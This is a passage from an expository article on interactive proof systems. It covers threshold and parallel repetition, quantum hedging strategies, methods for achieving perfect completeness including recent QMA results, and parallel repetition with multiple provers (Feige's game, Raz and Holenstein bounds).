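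- At a leaf, every x_j is 0 or 1, and F simply applies the rule to these verdicts.
- At a prover node, the prover can choose its k replies in any combination. F never decreases when one of the values rises, so the prover does best to choose the reply with the highest value in each copy. The maximum of F is therefore F of the k maxima.
- At a verifier node, the verifier draws its k messages independently. F is linear in each value separately, so its average is F of the k averages.

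At the root, every value is s. The best strategy is therefore to play each copy separately and as well as possible, and the soundness error under a threshold of t successes is exactly

C(k, t)·s^t·(1 − s)^(k−t) + C(k, t+1)·s^(t+1)·(1 − s)^(k−t−1) + … + s^k

This is the binomial tail, which also bounds a cheating prover's chance of success when the copies run in sequence. Molina notes that his proof extends to every monotone rule.

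In the game with replies A and B, suppose the prover must succeed in at least one of two copies. The joint node has value 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84 when both questions are 0, 0.92 when they differ, and 0.96 when both are 1. The average is 0.91, which equals 1 − 0.3², the value from playing the copies separately.

The proof fails for a prover who wants exactly one success. In that case F = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which decreases as x₁ increases if x₂ is above ½. The best reply in one copy then depends on how likely the other copy is to succeed, so the prover can benefit from looking at both questions before answering either.

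The proof still works if the copies do not run in step. When one copy advances while the others wait, only one of the k values changes, and F is increasing and linear in that value with the others fixed. A prover therefore gains nothing by choosing which copy to continue next.

The exact errors for threshold rules with copies run in sequence therefore also hold when the copies are run at once, so the verifier can use fewer copies than it would need under the generalized Chernoff bound. In the example with s = 0.3 and a threshold of 50 out of 100, the exact soundness error is 2.2 in 100,000, about a sixth of the figure from Linial and Luria's argument.

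### A quantum prover can hedge its bets

The induction relies on every question being a definite message that the prover can read before replying. This fails if the verifier sends quantum messages. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a superposition (a combination) of 0 and 1. It can also be entangled with another qubit that the verifier keeps, so that neither has a definite state of its own. The joint game then no longer splits into separate cases, each with one best reply, like the four rows of the table.

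Molina and Watrous found a game in which this makes a large difference. The verifier prepares two entangled qubits in an equal superposition of 00 and 11, keeps one and sends the other to the prover. The prover can do anything to its qubit before returning it. The verifier then measures whether the pair is in a target state, a superposition of 00 and 11 with weights of about 85% and 15%. The prover passes if the measurement finds the pair in that state.

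In a single copy, the prover can do no better than return its qubit unchanged, which passes with probability cos²(π/8), or about 0.854. If it does this in each of two copies, it fails both with probability 0.146², or about 0.021. In a game with the same value, a prover limited to classical messages could not make the probability of failing both any lower.

But a quantum prover can avoid failing both. It holds one qubit from each copy and reverses the sign of the part of their joint state in which both are 0, leaving the other parts unchanged. The two pairs are then in an equal superposition of two cases. In one, the first pair is in the target state and the second is in a state that always fails the test. In the other, their roles are reversed. Exactly one copy passes whichever case the verifier's measurement produces, so the prover is certain to pass one of the two tests, although it cannot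 be certain of passing either test on its own.

Molina and Watrous compare this to hedging in finance, where an investor offsets losses on one bet with gains on another. They imagine a cautious gambler who can play two favourable games but would be ruined by losing both. Quantum strategies eliminate this risk, whereas without them the gambler must either accept a risk of about 2% or not play.

The linked strategy hedges by always giving one success, but separate play gives 1.71 on average and passes both copies about 73% of the time. Molina proves that no strategy, quantum or otherwise, can achieve a higher average than separate play. So if linking the copies makes one threshold easier to reach, it must make another harder to reach.

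In *Quantum hedging in two-round prover-verifier interactions*, Arunachalam, Molina and Russo (2013) studied a family of games similar to this one, with different starting and target states, and worked out exactly when a prover can be certain of at least one success. When the starting state is the equal superposition of 00 and 11, a prover with enough copies can guarantee a success for every target state that combines 00 and 11 with positive weights. In one of these games, a prover passes a single copy only about 69% of the time but can guarantee a success with four. They also found that hedging becomes impossible if the prover may decline to answer and have the game start again.

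Under the all-accept rule, even a quantum prover gains nothing by linking the copies. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) points out that this is not obvious, because the prover need not treat the copies separately. Molina and Watrous give a proof for two copies of a one-round game.

Goldreich's reduction needs only a bound on the probability that all copies accept, so it also works for quantum provers. Molina (2020) makes this argument in *Parallel repetition with a threshold in quantum interactive proofs*, using Impagliazzo and Kabanets's version of the generalized Chernoff bound. If a quantum prover can pass one copy with probability at most s, it passes at least k(s + δ) of k copies with probability at most exp(−2kδ²). Hornby, in *Concentration Bounds from Parallel Repetition Theorems*, had already shown that a threshold reduces both errors in quantum interactive proofs, but his analysis required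 somewhat more copies for very small errors.

This bound applies only to thresholds above the average number of successes a cheating prover can achieve, so the hedging game does not contradict it. In that game, the average is 1.71 successes out of two, and the hedging prover needs only one. A verifier trying to catch cheating would set the threshold above the average anyway. The verifier can then rely on the same exponential bound against a quantum prover as against an ordinary one, but not on the exact binomial formula.

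## Removing completeness error altogether

Repeating a protocol can make its completeness error arbitrarily small, but not zero. In the hashing protocol for graphs, for example, even a perfect prover fails when no graph in the set hashes to the value the verifier draws, which can happen with probability up to 0.72. At that probability, 100 runs all fail with probability 0.72^100, or about five in a quadrillion, and the verifier then rejects a true claim if its threshold is one success or more. A threshold of zero would prevent this, but the verifier would also accept every false claim.

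To remove the error, the designer has to change the protocol so that the runs cannot all fail. This is possible for every interactive proof with non-quantum messages. The method removes only the error that comes from the verifier's coins. An honest prover who makes mistakes, like the one who misjudges the balls one time in ten, can still get a true claim rejected.

### Shifting the verifier's coins

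The simplest case is a proof with one message, where the prover sends a written proof and the verifier tosses coins to decide how to check it. Let b be the number of coins. Suppose that for a true claim, the honest prover's written proof passes the check for all but a fraction ε of the 2^b possible coin strings. For a false claim, no written proof passes for more than a fraction ε of them. The new protocol has four steps:

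1. The prover sends the written proof and a list of k shifts, each of which is a string of b bits.
2. The verifier tosses its b coins once.
3. For each shift, the verifier flips the coins in the positions where the shift has a 1, and runs the original check with the resulting string.
4. The verifier accepts if at least one of the k checks passes.

For example, suppose a check with three coins fails on a true claim only for the strings 000 and 011, so its completeness error is 1/4. The prover sends the shifts 000, which leaves the coins unchanged, and 001, which flips the last one. If the coins come up 000 or 011, the unshifted check fails, but the second shift changes them to 001 or 010, respectively, and the check passes. For the other six strings, the unshifted check already passes, so the verifier accepts whatever its coins.

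Suppose the claim is false and the best written proof passes for only one of the eight strings. The two shifts can turn at most two of the eight strings into that one, so the soundness error rises from 1/8 to at most 1/4.

With more coins, a counting argument shows that suitable shifts exist. Suppose that repetition has reduced both errors to 2^−20, or about one in a million, that the repeated check uses 1,000 coins, and that the prover picks 51 shifts independently at random. For any fixed coin string, each shifted string is uniformly random, so the check fails on it with probability at most 2^−20, and all 51 checks fail with probability at most 2^−1020. There are 2^1000 coin strings, so by the union bound, the probability that all 51 checks fail for at least one string is at most 2^1000 × 2^−1020 = 2^−20.

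Since this is less than 1, at least one list of 51 shifts works for every coin string, and all but about one list in a million do. An honest prover with unlimited computing power can find such a list, so the completeness error is zero.

If the claim is false, the prover must still send its written proof and its shifts before the verifier tosses the coins. Each shifted string is uniformly random whatever the shift, so each check passes with probability at most 2^−20. The probability that at least one of the 51 checks passes is at most 51 × 2^−20, or about 5 in 100,000. The order matters because a prover that saw the coins first could choose a shift that turned them into any string it liked, and would convince the verifier every time if even one string made a check pass.

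The soundness error grows in proportion to the number of shifts, so both errors have to be small beforehand, which is easy to achieve with more repetition. Doubling the number of runs doubles the number of coins to 2,000 and reduces the errors to about 2^−40. By the same calculation, 51 shifts are still enough, and the soundness error with the shifts is about 5 in 100 billion.

Perfect completeness also depends on the prover choosing the shifts. If the verifier drew them at random, it could reject a true claim, though with probability at most 2^−1020. A prover who cannot check a list against all 2^1000 coin strings could send a random one instead, but this would introduce the same completeness error.

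*Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)* (Goldreich and Zuckerman, 1997) removes completeness error from one-message proofs without using shifts. It starts with a stronger method of error reduction. Suppose that, after this reduction, fewer than 2^499 of the 2^1000 coin strings give the wrong verdict. There are 2^500 possible first halves, so for a true claim, at least one does not begin any wrong string. The prover sends that half, and the verifier tosses only the other 500 coins. For a false claim, fewer than 2^499 of the 2^500 second halves can lead to acceptance, whichever first half the prover sends, so the soundness error is below ½. Independent repetition is not efficient enough for this argument, since in the example above it reached an error of only 2^−20 with 1,000 coins.

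### From one message to a whole conversation

Clemens Lautemann used shifts in 1983 to prove a result about randomised algorithms. Stathis Zachos and Martin Fürer then applied the idea to proofs with a fixed number of messages. Their method handled the messages one at a time and enlarged the protocol at each step, so it failed when the number of messages grew with the length of the claim. Fürer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989), in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems*, solved this problem by shifting the coins of the whole conversation at once.

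They start from a public-coin protocol. Let b now be the total number of coins in all rounds, and suppose that repetition has already reduced both errors below 1/(3b). The prover first sends b shifts, each long enough to cover all b coins. The two parties then play b copies of the protocol at once. In each round, the verifier sends a single random string, and both parties apply the matching part of each shift to it to get the verifier's message in each copy. The prover replies in every copy, and the verifier accepts if at least one copy accepts.

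For a true claim, the honest prover plays its original strategy in every copy. That strategy determines which coin strings lead to acceptance, so the counting argument works as before.

For a false claim, there is no fixed set of accepting strings, because a cheating prover can adapt its answers as the conversation goes on. It can also base its answers in one copy on its prospects in the others. But if it could get a particular copy accepted with probability greater than ε, it could do equally well in the original protocol by treating the real conversation as that copy and working out the others privately. It would have the information to do this because all copies use the same coins with different shifts. The probability that any given copy accepts is therefore at most ε. By the union bound, which holds even though the copies are far from independent, the probability that at least one accepts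 is at most bε, which is less than 1/3.

The method adds one message, the list of shifts at the start. If the original protocol has private coins, Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to public coins adds two more. That conversion can destroy perfect completeness, so it has to be done before this method is applied. For proofs with a fixed number of messages, the extra messages make no difference in theory. Babai showed how to shorten such proofs to two messages, and Fürer and colleagues note that a similar argument works for proofs with perfect completeness.

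The added work is greater for the prover. With 1,000 coins, it must play 1,000 copies, and it may need an enormous amount of computation to ensure its shifts cover every coin string. A random list of shifts fails to cover them all with probability below 2^−1000, so a prover with limited computing power can come extremely close to perfect completeness but may be unable to guarantee it.

Perfect completeness also holds when the verifier's coins are biased or come from a pseudorandom generator, as Fürer and colleagues point out, because the verifier accepts a true claim for every coin string. Soundness is not guaranteed with such coins, because a cheating prover may be able to exploit the bias, as in the ball test with an unfair coin.

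### Why the same is not possible for soundness

Reversing the shift protocol, so that the verifier accepts only if every shifted check passes, would not remove soundness error. For a false claim and a given written proof, some shifts guarantee that at least one check fails, but a cheating prover has no reason to send them. It could send the same shift 51 times, leaving the soundness error unchanged. If the verifier drew the shifts instead, it might still draw ones that allow every check to pass.

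No other method can remove soundness error from all interactive proofs either, unless every claim with an interactive proof also has a short written one. If soundness error is zero, a record of an accepting conversation and the verifier's coins is a written proof, so only claims in NP can have interactive proofs of this kind. Fürer and colleagues show that this holds even when the coins are private, because a reader who has the coins can compute what the verifier would send at each step and compare it with the record.

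Conversely, every claim in NP has a proof with zero soundness error, since the prover can send the written proof. Requiring zero soundness error therefore shrinks the class of provable claims to exactly NP.

The argument fails for the ball test, where a record might show that the verifier swapped the balls and the prover answered "swapped". A lucky prover could produce the same record with two identical balls, so somebody who reads it later can't conclude that the balls differ.

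The two errors differ because an honest prover can do extra work to ensure that the verifier never rejects a true claim, but the verifier cannot rely on a cheating prover to help expose a false one.

### Perfect completeness for quantum proofs

The question was much harder for the class QMA (quantum Merlin–Arthur), in which the prover sends a single quantum state and the verifier checks it with a quantum computer. The verifier's randomness comes from measuring a quantum state, so there is no string of coin flips to shift. In 2000, Alexei Kitaev and John Watrous showed how to achieve perfect completeness for quantum proofs with at least three messages, but researchers still did not know how to do it with one or two.

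For each claim, a matrix E, called the acceptance operator, determines how likely the verifier is to accept each quantum proof. If the proof has m qubits, E has 2^m rows and columns. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The largest eigenvalue of E is the highest probability with which any quantum proof can make the verifier accept. In QMA, this eigenvalue is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one. Perfect completeness requires a new verifier for which this probability is exactly 1 whenever the claim is true.

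Aaronson showed why this is difficult in *On Perfect Completeness for QMA* (2008). He considered a verifier with access to a quantum oracle, a black box that it can use but not open. The box rotates a qubit by an unknown angle θ, which is either zero or between 1 and 2 radians, and the prover claims that θ is not zero. A quantum computer can distinguish the two cases with a small error after a few uses of the box, but Aaronson proved that no verifier can do so with perfect completeness.

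*Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025) gives a shorter version of the proof for a similar choice of angles. The determinant of the verifier's rejection matrix is the product of 1 − λ over all eigenvalues λ of E. If some proof passes with certainty, one of the eigenvalues is 1 and the determinant is zero. With perfect completeness, this would have to happen at every angle between 1 and 2. But the determinant is a polynomial in sin θ and cos θ, so if it is zero throughout an interval, it is zero everywhere. It would therefore be zero at θ = 0 as well, and some proof would convince the verifier of a false claim with certainty.

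This argument holds for any finite verifier running time and proof size. It rules out any method that turns an arbitrary QMA verifier into one with perfect completeness while treating the original as a black box. Aaronson concluded that a successful method would have to represent the numbers inside the quantum computation explicitly, or do something similar.

*Achieving Perfect Completeness in Classical-Witness Quantum Merlin-Arthur Proof Systems* (Jordan, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2011) removes completeness error for ordinary written proofs that a quantum computer checks. It builds the verifier from gates (the basic operations of a quantum computer) that make its probability of accepting, p, a whole number divided by a known power of two. The prover can then send the exact value of p along with the proof. The verifier rejects if the stated value is below 2/3. Otherwise, it runs the original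 check with probability ½, and with probability ½ it ignores the proof and accepts with probability 1 minus the stated value. An honest prover therefore succeeds with probability ½·p + ½·(1 − p) = ½.

A quantum technique called rewinding then raises the acceptance probability from ½ to 1. If the first attempt fails, the verifier reverses the computation, changes the sign of one part of the state and runs it again. An acceptance probability of a becomes a + 4a(1 − a)², which equals 1 when a = ½. For a false claim, p is at most 1/3 but the prover has to state at least 2/3, so a is at most 1/3 and the final acceptance probability is at most 25/27. Repetition with the all-accept rule can then reduce the soundness error without affecting completeness.

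### How close black-box methods can get

Before anyone found such a method for quantum proofs, *QMA = QMA1 with an infinite counter* (Jeffery and Witteveen, 2025) gave a protocol that came very close to perfect completeness while still treating the verifier as a black box. The prover attaches to its proof a counter in a superposition of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each value has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of finding that value. Amplitudes can be negative, so two contributions to the same outcome can cancel.

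The verifier runs the original check and increases the counter by one if the check fails. Unless the counter is at zero, the verifier then performs a step much like rewinding. If the original proof passes with probability p, the amplitude for rejecting at counter value d is proportional to (1 − 2p) times the counter's original amplitude at d − 1, plus 2p times its original amplitude at d. For p = 2/3, these factors are −1/3 and 4/3, so the two terms cancel if each original amplitude is a quarter of the one before it. An honest prover gives the counter these amplitudes, and with an infinite counter the verifier never rejects.

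A real counter is finite, so nothing cancels its last amplitude, but this amplitude is tiny. Ten qubits can count up to 1,023, which brings the completeness error below 2^−4000 in this example. Each further qubit doubles the length of the counter and so roughly squares the error. The completeness error can therefore be doubly exponentially small, meaning 2^(−2^r), where r can grow as any fixed power of the claim's length. The soundness error gets up to nine times larger, so the verifier has to reduce it by ordinary methods first.

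Aaronson and colleagues proved that no black-box method can do better. If a polynomial in sin θ and cos θ is very small at most angles, its degree limits how much larger it can be at the others. For completeness, they apply this to a determinant whose degree grows with the size of the matrix. That size is exponential in the number of qubits, so the completeness error can be doubly exponentially small but no smaller. For soundness, they use the sum of the eigenvalues of E instead. Its degree does not depend on the size of the matrix, so the soundness error can only be exponentially small. They relate this difference to the definitions, since completeness requires only one eigenvalue of E to be close to 1, whereas soundness requires all of them to be close to 0.

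### Closing the history into a cycle

In April 2026, *En Route to a Standard QMA1 vs. QCMA Oracle Separation* still listed perfect completeness for QMA as an open problem. Grewal and Rudolph solved it that September in *QMA has perfect completeness*. They report that a generative AI system proposed the core argument, which they then verified and simplified.

Jordan and colleagues had the prover state its exact probability of success. This may not work for a quantum proof, because that probability is the largest eigenvalue of a huge matrix and may have no exact description short enough to send. Grewal and Rudolph found a different number that can be described exactly and briefly enough to send.

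They first rebuild the verifier from gates whose matrices contain only 0, 1, ½ and −½, so every entry of E is a whole number divided by a known power of two. They then double E to get a matrix A. If the claim is true, A's largest eigenvalue is at least 4/3, so applying A repeatedly makes some states grow. If the claim is false, all of A's eigenvalues are at most 2/3, so every state shrinks.

The prover picks a string z of m bits and sends Γ, the diagonal entry for z in the matrix A^ℓ. Γ is an exact fraction of manageable length because it comes from multiplying and adding entries of A. If the claim is true, Γ is also large for at least one z, because the diagonal entries of A^ℓ add up to at least (4/3)^ℓ. With m = 10 and ℓ = 63, the 1,024 diagonal entries add up to at least 74 million, so at least one exceeds 72,000.

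Along with z and Γ, the prover sends a history state, which is a superposition of the starting state and the states reached after each of ℓ applications of A, each labelled with a clock value. To return from the last state to the first, the verifier's test keeps only the part of the last state corresponding to z and divides it by Γ. If Γ is correct, the result is exactly the starting state, so the history forms a closed cycle, and moving every state forward one step leaves the superposition unchanged.

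A case where A is a single number shows why the prover cannot form such a cycle for a false claim. Suppose the original verifier accepts a true claim with probability 3/4, so A is 3/2. The stages are 1, 3/2 and 9/4, and dividing the last by Γ = 9/4 gives 1 again. If the verifier accepts a false claim with probability 1/4, A is 1/2 and the stages are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. To get back to 1, the prover would have to claim Γ = 1/4, but the verifier rejects any Γ below 2.

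The verifier tests whether one step around the cycle changes the state, using a circuit that rejects with probability proportional to the squared length of the change. The step leaves an honest history state unchanged, so the verifier accepts it with certainty. For a false claim, the step shrinks every state to at most 2/3 of its length, whatever z and Γ the prover sends, so the change is at least 1/3 of the original length. The circuit scales this down by a factor of at most eight, so the verifier rejects with probability at least (1/24)², or 1/576. The verifier never has to check that Γ is correct. The soundness error is at most 575/576, and 633 parallel copies under the all-accept rule bring it below 1/3 while keeping completeness perfect.

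The history state resembles Jeffery and Witteveen's counter, whose amplitudes also change by a constant factor at each step. They needed an infinite counter because a finite one leaves an uncancelled amplitude at the end. Grewal and Rudolph avoid this leftover amplitude by joining the end to the beginning.

The construction avoids Aaronson's barrier because it uses the exact numbers inside the verifier. If the verifier depended on a box with an arbitrary angle θ, the entries of E could involve sines and cosines with no finite description, and the prover might have no exact Γ to send. The method still works with a classical oracle because it only looks up bits, which introduces no such numbers.

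Replacing a gate with a close approximation can turn an acceptance probability of 1 into one slightly below 1, so quantum computers with different gates might have been able to check different claims with perfect completeness. Grewal and Rudolph settled this question by showing that one small set of standard gates is enough to check every problem in QMA with perfect completeness. Their result also implies that quantum 3-SAT is as hard as any problem in QMA. Quantum 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some quantum state exactly satisfies every constraint in a list, where each constraint involves three qubits.

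### Two-message quantum proofs and the remaining cases

One day later, Liu and Vidick (2026) released their own proof for QMA in *Achieving perfect completeness for one- and two-message quantum proof systems*. Their first version used the same history state but tested it differently, and a revised version needs no clock. They compare their test to the shift argument. One part of the test works like accepting if any of many trials succeeds, which makes the completeness error small, and another part uses an exact number from the prover to remove the remaining error.

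Liu and Vidick also proved that two-message quantum proofs, in which the verifier asks one question and the prover answers, can have perfect completeness. Their method has three steps.

The first step adjusts the honest prover's chance of success to exactly ½. If the prover normally succeeds with probability p, it adds a qubit to its answer that gives 1 with probability 1/(2p) when measured, and the verifier also requires this result to be 1. The prover then succeeds with probability p × 1/(2p) = ½. The extra condition cannot increase a prover's chance of success when the claim is false.

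In the second step, the verifier stores its decision in a qubit without measuring it, sends the other qubits back to the prover and asks for a qubit that is maximally entangled with the stored one. An honest prover can always do this if acceptance and rejection were exactly equally likely. If the original soundness error was 1/3, a cheating prover passes this test with probability at most about 0.971.

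The protocol now has four messages, and the third step reduces them to two. The verifier knows the conversation's starting state and the state in which it should end. It prepares a superposition of the two, and the prover runs the conversation forward from the start and backward from the end. For a true claim, both runs reach the same state in the middle. The soundness error rises to about 0.993, but parallel repetition can reduce it. The final protocol has the same number of messages as the original, whereas earlier methods for quantum proofs added one or two.

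Perfect completeness remains an open problem for BQP, the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve with small error and without a prover. Grewal and Rudolph point out that no prover can supply the exact value of Γ, and it is unclear how the computer could find it alone.

The question is also open for QMA(2), where the verifier receives two quantum proofs guaranteed to be unentangled with each other. Soundness limits the acceptance probability only for such unentangled pairs. The matrix E may have entangled eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues, so A need not shrink every state when the claim is false. The proof that the cycle cannot close therefore no longer works.

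## Why several provers change the result

The results so far on parallel repetition concern a single prover. When two or more provers cannot communicate with each other, running copies of a test in parallel can reduce the soundness error much less than running them in sequence. For some tests, adding a second parallel copy does not reduce it at all.

### Games with separated provers

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced interactive proofs with several provers in 1988. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser compare the provers to two bank-robbery suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Innocent suspects are more convincing this way, because each can corroborate the other's story without having heard it.

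The simplest case is a one-round game with two provers. The verifier draws a pair of questions (x, y) from a known distribution and sends x to prover 1 and y to prover 2. Each prover sees only its own question and sends back an answer. The verifier then accepts or rejects by applying a fixed rule to the questions and answers. The provers can agree beforehand on a strategy for getting the verifier to accept.

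A strategy consists of two functions, one giving prover 1's answer to every x and the other giving prover 2's answer to every y. As with one prover, the value of the game is the highest acceptance probability that any strategy achieves. For a false claim, this value is the soundness error. The provers cannot increase the value by sharing random bits in advance.

Suppose two provers claim that a logical formula can be satisfied. The formula has m clauses of three variables each, such as "p or q or not r". The verifier picks a clause at random, asks prover 1 for the values of its three variables, and asks prover 2 for the value of one of them, also picked at random. It accepts if prover 1's values satisfy the clause and prover 2 gives the same value for the shared variable.

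A single prover who saw both questions could choose values that satisfy each clause and always pass. With two provers, prover 2's answers form one fixed assignment to all the variables. If the formula cannot be satisfied, this assignment violates at least one clause. When the verifier picks that clause, prover 1 has to contradict prover 2 on at least one variable, so overall the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/(3m).

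This margin shrinks as the formula gets longer. But the PCP theorem, a central result about proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few symbols, converts any such formula into a game with a margin that stays fixed. Rao and Moharrami (2010) state in *Lecture 10 + additional notes* that the game has value 1 if the formula can be satisfied, and otherwise a value below 1 by a fixed amount. Researchers wanted to widen this margin without adding provers or rounds, and parallel repetition was the obvious method to try.

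### A game that is no harder when played twice

In 1991, Uriel Feige constructed a game whose value stays the same when the provers play two copies at once. The verifier sends each of the two provers an independent, uniformly random bit. Each prover then names one of the two provers and says which bit that prover received, for example "prover 1 has 0". They win if they make the same claim and it is true. The University of Washington's *Feige's Noninteractive Agreement (NA) 2P1R game* gives the same rules.

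The provers can win half the time. Prover 1 always reports its own bit, and prover 2 always says "prover 1 has 0", so they win whenever x = 0.

They cannot do better. There are four equally likely pairs of bits, so a better strategy would have to win on at least three of them. It would then win for both values of y with some particular x, and for both values of x with some particular y. With that x, prover 1 gives a single answer that is true whatever y is, so it must be naming itself. With that y, prover 2 must be naming itself for the same reason. But the strategy must also win when this x and this y occur together, which is impossible because the two answers then name different provers.

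Now suppose the verifier plays two copies at once, with bits x₁ and y₁ in the first and x₂ and y₂ in the second. The provers use this strategy:

| | Answer in copy 1 | Answer in copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover 1, who sees x₁ and x₂ | "prover 1 has x₁" | "prover 2 has x₁" |
| Prover 2, who sees y₁ and y₂ | "prover 1 has y₂" | "prover 2 has y₂" |

Prover 1's claim is true in copy 1, and prover 2's claim is true in copy 2. In each copy, the other prover makes the same claim if x₁ = y₂. The provers therefore win both copies if x₁ = y₂, which happens with probability ½, and lose both otherwise. No strategy can win both more often, because it would then win copy 1 more than half the time.

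Each copy still succeeds only half the time, but the two copies either both succeed or both fail. Rao and Moharrami write the probability of winning both as ½ × 1. The first factor is the chance of winning copy 1, and the second is the chance of winning copy 2 given that copy 1 is won. The second factor is 1 because x₁ and y₂ are equal whenever copy 1 is won, so prover 1 effectively knows prover 2's bit in copy 2 even though the provers never communicate.

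With more copies, the provers can pair them up and use the same trick in each pair. They then win all 20 copies with probability at least (½)^10, or 1 in 1,024, whereas 20 runs in sequence would reduce their chance to about one in a million.

### Where the single-prover proof fails

The game-tree proof assumes that a single prover sees every question and chooses the best reply to each, so the value of a one-round game is an average of maxima.

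With two provers, each sees only part of the tree. Prover 1 cannot distinguish two nodes that have the same x but different y, so it must give the same answer at both. If we let the provers choose the best pair of answers separately at each node of Feige's game, they would win at all four nodes, and we would calculate a value of 1 instead of ½. To find the true value, we average over question pairs for each whole strategy, then take the maximum of these averages.

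This maximum cannot be taken separately for each copy. In one copy of Feige's game, each prover has 16 strategies, since it can give any of four answers to each of two questions. If it plays two copies separately, it has 16 × 16 = 256 strategies. If it lets each answer depend on both questions it receives, it has 65,536, including the winning strategy in the table, which is impossible when the copies are played separately. Under that strategy, success in each copy depends on x₁ and y₂, one question from each copy, so the average of the product is no longer the product of the averages.

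Sequential repetition still reduces the soundness error to s^k because, as with one prover, the provers can do no better in the next run than in a single copy, whatever happened in earlier runs. They may communicate between runs, but not during one. The trick in Feige's game does not work here because prover 2 would have to state y₂ in the first run, before the verifier has drawn it.

### How researchers discovered the mistake

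At first, researchers expected parallel runs with several provers to be independent. Fortnow and colleagues relied on this assumption in a 1988 conference paper, where they claimed they could compress long proofs with several provers into one or two rounds. They reasoned that the runs would be independent if the provers could not use the protocol to communicate. They later found the error and withdrew the claims.

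Fortnow's 1989 thesis has the first counterexample. The verifier sends random bits a and b to the two provers, who reply with bits c and d. It accepts if "a or c" differs from "b or d", where "or" gives 0 only if both bits are 0. The value is ½. When two copies are played in parallel, each prover can answer 0 in both if it received two zeros, and 1 in both otherwise. Its two "or" results are then both 0 with probability ¼ and both 1 with probability ¾. The provers win both copies when their results differ, which happens with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8 instead of the expected ¼.

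A small change makes the example as extreme as Feige's. Holenstein (2009), in *Parallel Repetition*, considers the version in which the verifier never sends a 1 to both provers. One copy then has value 2/3, and so do two copies. The provers achieve 2/3 on two copies by answering each copy with the bit they received in the other.

In Fortnow's original game, the provers always lose a copy in which both receive a 1, so they win k copies with probability at most (3/4)^k. Fortnow and colleagues could not find a game in which the probability of winning all k copies fails to decrease exponentially with k, but they could not prove that no such game exists.

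### How fast the value falls with two provers

Oleg Verbitsky took the first step in 1994, when he proved that if a game's value is below 1, the value of k copies tends to zero as k grows. Suppose the game has m equally likely question pairs. A strategy for k copies wins on some of the m^k possible lists of question pairs. The density Hales–Jewett theorem implies that for any fixed fraction, however small, if k is large enough, every set containing at least that fraction of the lists contains a "combinatorial line". A line has m lists, one for each question pair. The lists are identical in some positions, and each list has its own question pair in all the other positions.

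If the provers won on every list in such a line, they could win a single copy every time. Each would put its real question in all the changing positions, fill in the rest with the fixed questions, and give the answer that the repeated strategy prescribes in one of the changing positions. This is impossible if the value is below 1, so the fraction of lists on which the provers win must shrink to zero as the number of copies grows. But the theorem may need far too many copies for any practical use.

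Ran Raz proved in 1998 that the decrease is exponential for every two-prover game with value below 1. Holenstein simplified the proof and improved the rate. Write ε for 1 minus the value of one copy, and ℓ for the number of bits needed to write down both provers' answers. Holenstein's bound on the value of k copies is

(1 − ε³/6000)^(k/ℓ)

Raz's proof had ε^32 in place of ε³. For ε = 0.1, this difference alone increases the number of copies by a factor of 10^29.

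The bound is still very loose for small games. In Feige's game, where ε = ½ and ℓ = 4, the bound requires about 2.65 million copies to guarantee an error below one in a million, whereas 20 runs in sequence are enough. Holenstein did not try to optimise the constant 6000. The theorem is important because it shows that the error decreases exponentially for every game, at a rate that does not depend on how many questions the verifier can ask.

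The proof considers the copies one at a time. Suppose the provers have won some of them. Unless winning all of those was extremely unlikely, there is another copy that they win with probability only slightly above the value of a single game. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exponential decrease.

Holenstein proves by contradiction that such a copy exists. If there were none, two provers playing a single game could place their real questions in one of the other copies, make up the remaining questions as if the first copies had succeeded, and answer as the repeated strategy prescribes. They would then win the single game more often than is possible. A single prover could carry out all these steps, but two provers have to make up matching questions without communicating, and the condition that the first copies succeeded may link one prover's questions to the other's.

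The provers use this link in Feige's game, where success in copy 1 forces y₂ to equal x₁. But its effect is limited, because learning that an event of probability 2^−d happened changes the distribution of all the questions by at most d bits in total. One bit is enough to stop the second of two copies from reducing the error, but a few bits spread among thousands of copies barely affect most of them.

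The two provers then assign slightly different probabilities to each way of filling in the missing questions. To agree on one, they use shared randomness to generate a list of possibilities, each paired with a random number between 0 and 1. Each prover takes the first possibility whose number is below the probability it assigns to that possibility. They choose differently only if a number falls between their two probabilities, which is rare.

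The provers also have to agree on answers in the copies that have already succeeded, which is why the bound depends on the answer length ℓ. Feige and Verbitsky showed that some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable by constructing games with value at most ¾ in which the number of copies needed to reduce the value to 1/8 grows without limit as the answers get longer.

The answer length does not matter, though, in an important class called projection games, where one prover's answer leaves the other with at most one acceptable answer. The formula game is a projection game because prover 1's values determine what prover 2 has to say about the shared variable, and Feige's game is one because the answers have to match. Rao proved in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound* (2010) that the value of k copies of such a game is at most (1 − ε/2)^(αεk), where α is a fixed positive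 constant. The bound does not depend on the answer length because provers whose answers often match cannot be using all possible answers equally. If two people independently choose words and often choose the same one, they must have a few favourites in common.

Rao also proved a threshold result for every two-prover game. The probability of winning more than a fraction 1 − ε + δ of the copies falls exponentially, so the verifier can tolerate some failures by honest provers. This is useful for the CHSH game, a test from quantum physics in which the verifier sends each prover a random bit and each replies with a bit. Their answers have to differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise. Ordinary provers win at most 75% of the time, but provers who share entangled qubits can win about 85% of the time. A threshold of 80% over many copies therefore separates the two kinds of provers almost perfectly.

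### A limit on the rate

After these results, researchers still hoped for "strong" parallel repetition, in which the number of copies needed is proportional to 1/ε, as it is for sequential runs. Raz showed that this is false in general, using a game on a cycle with an odd number m of points. The provers claim they can colour the points with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible on an odd cycle. Half the time, the verifier asks both provers for the colour of the same point and expects equal answers. The other half, it asks for the colours of two neighbouring points and expects different answers.

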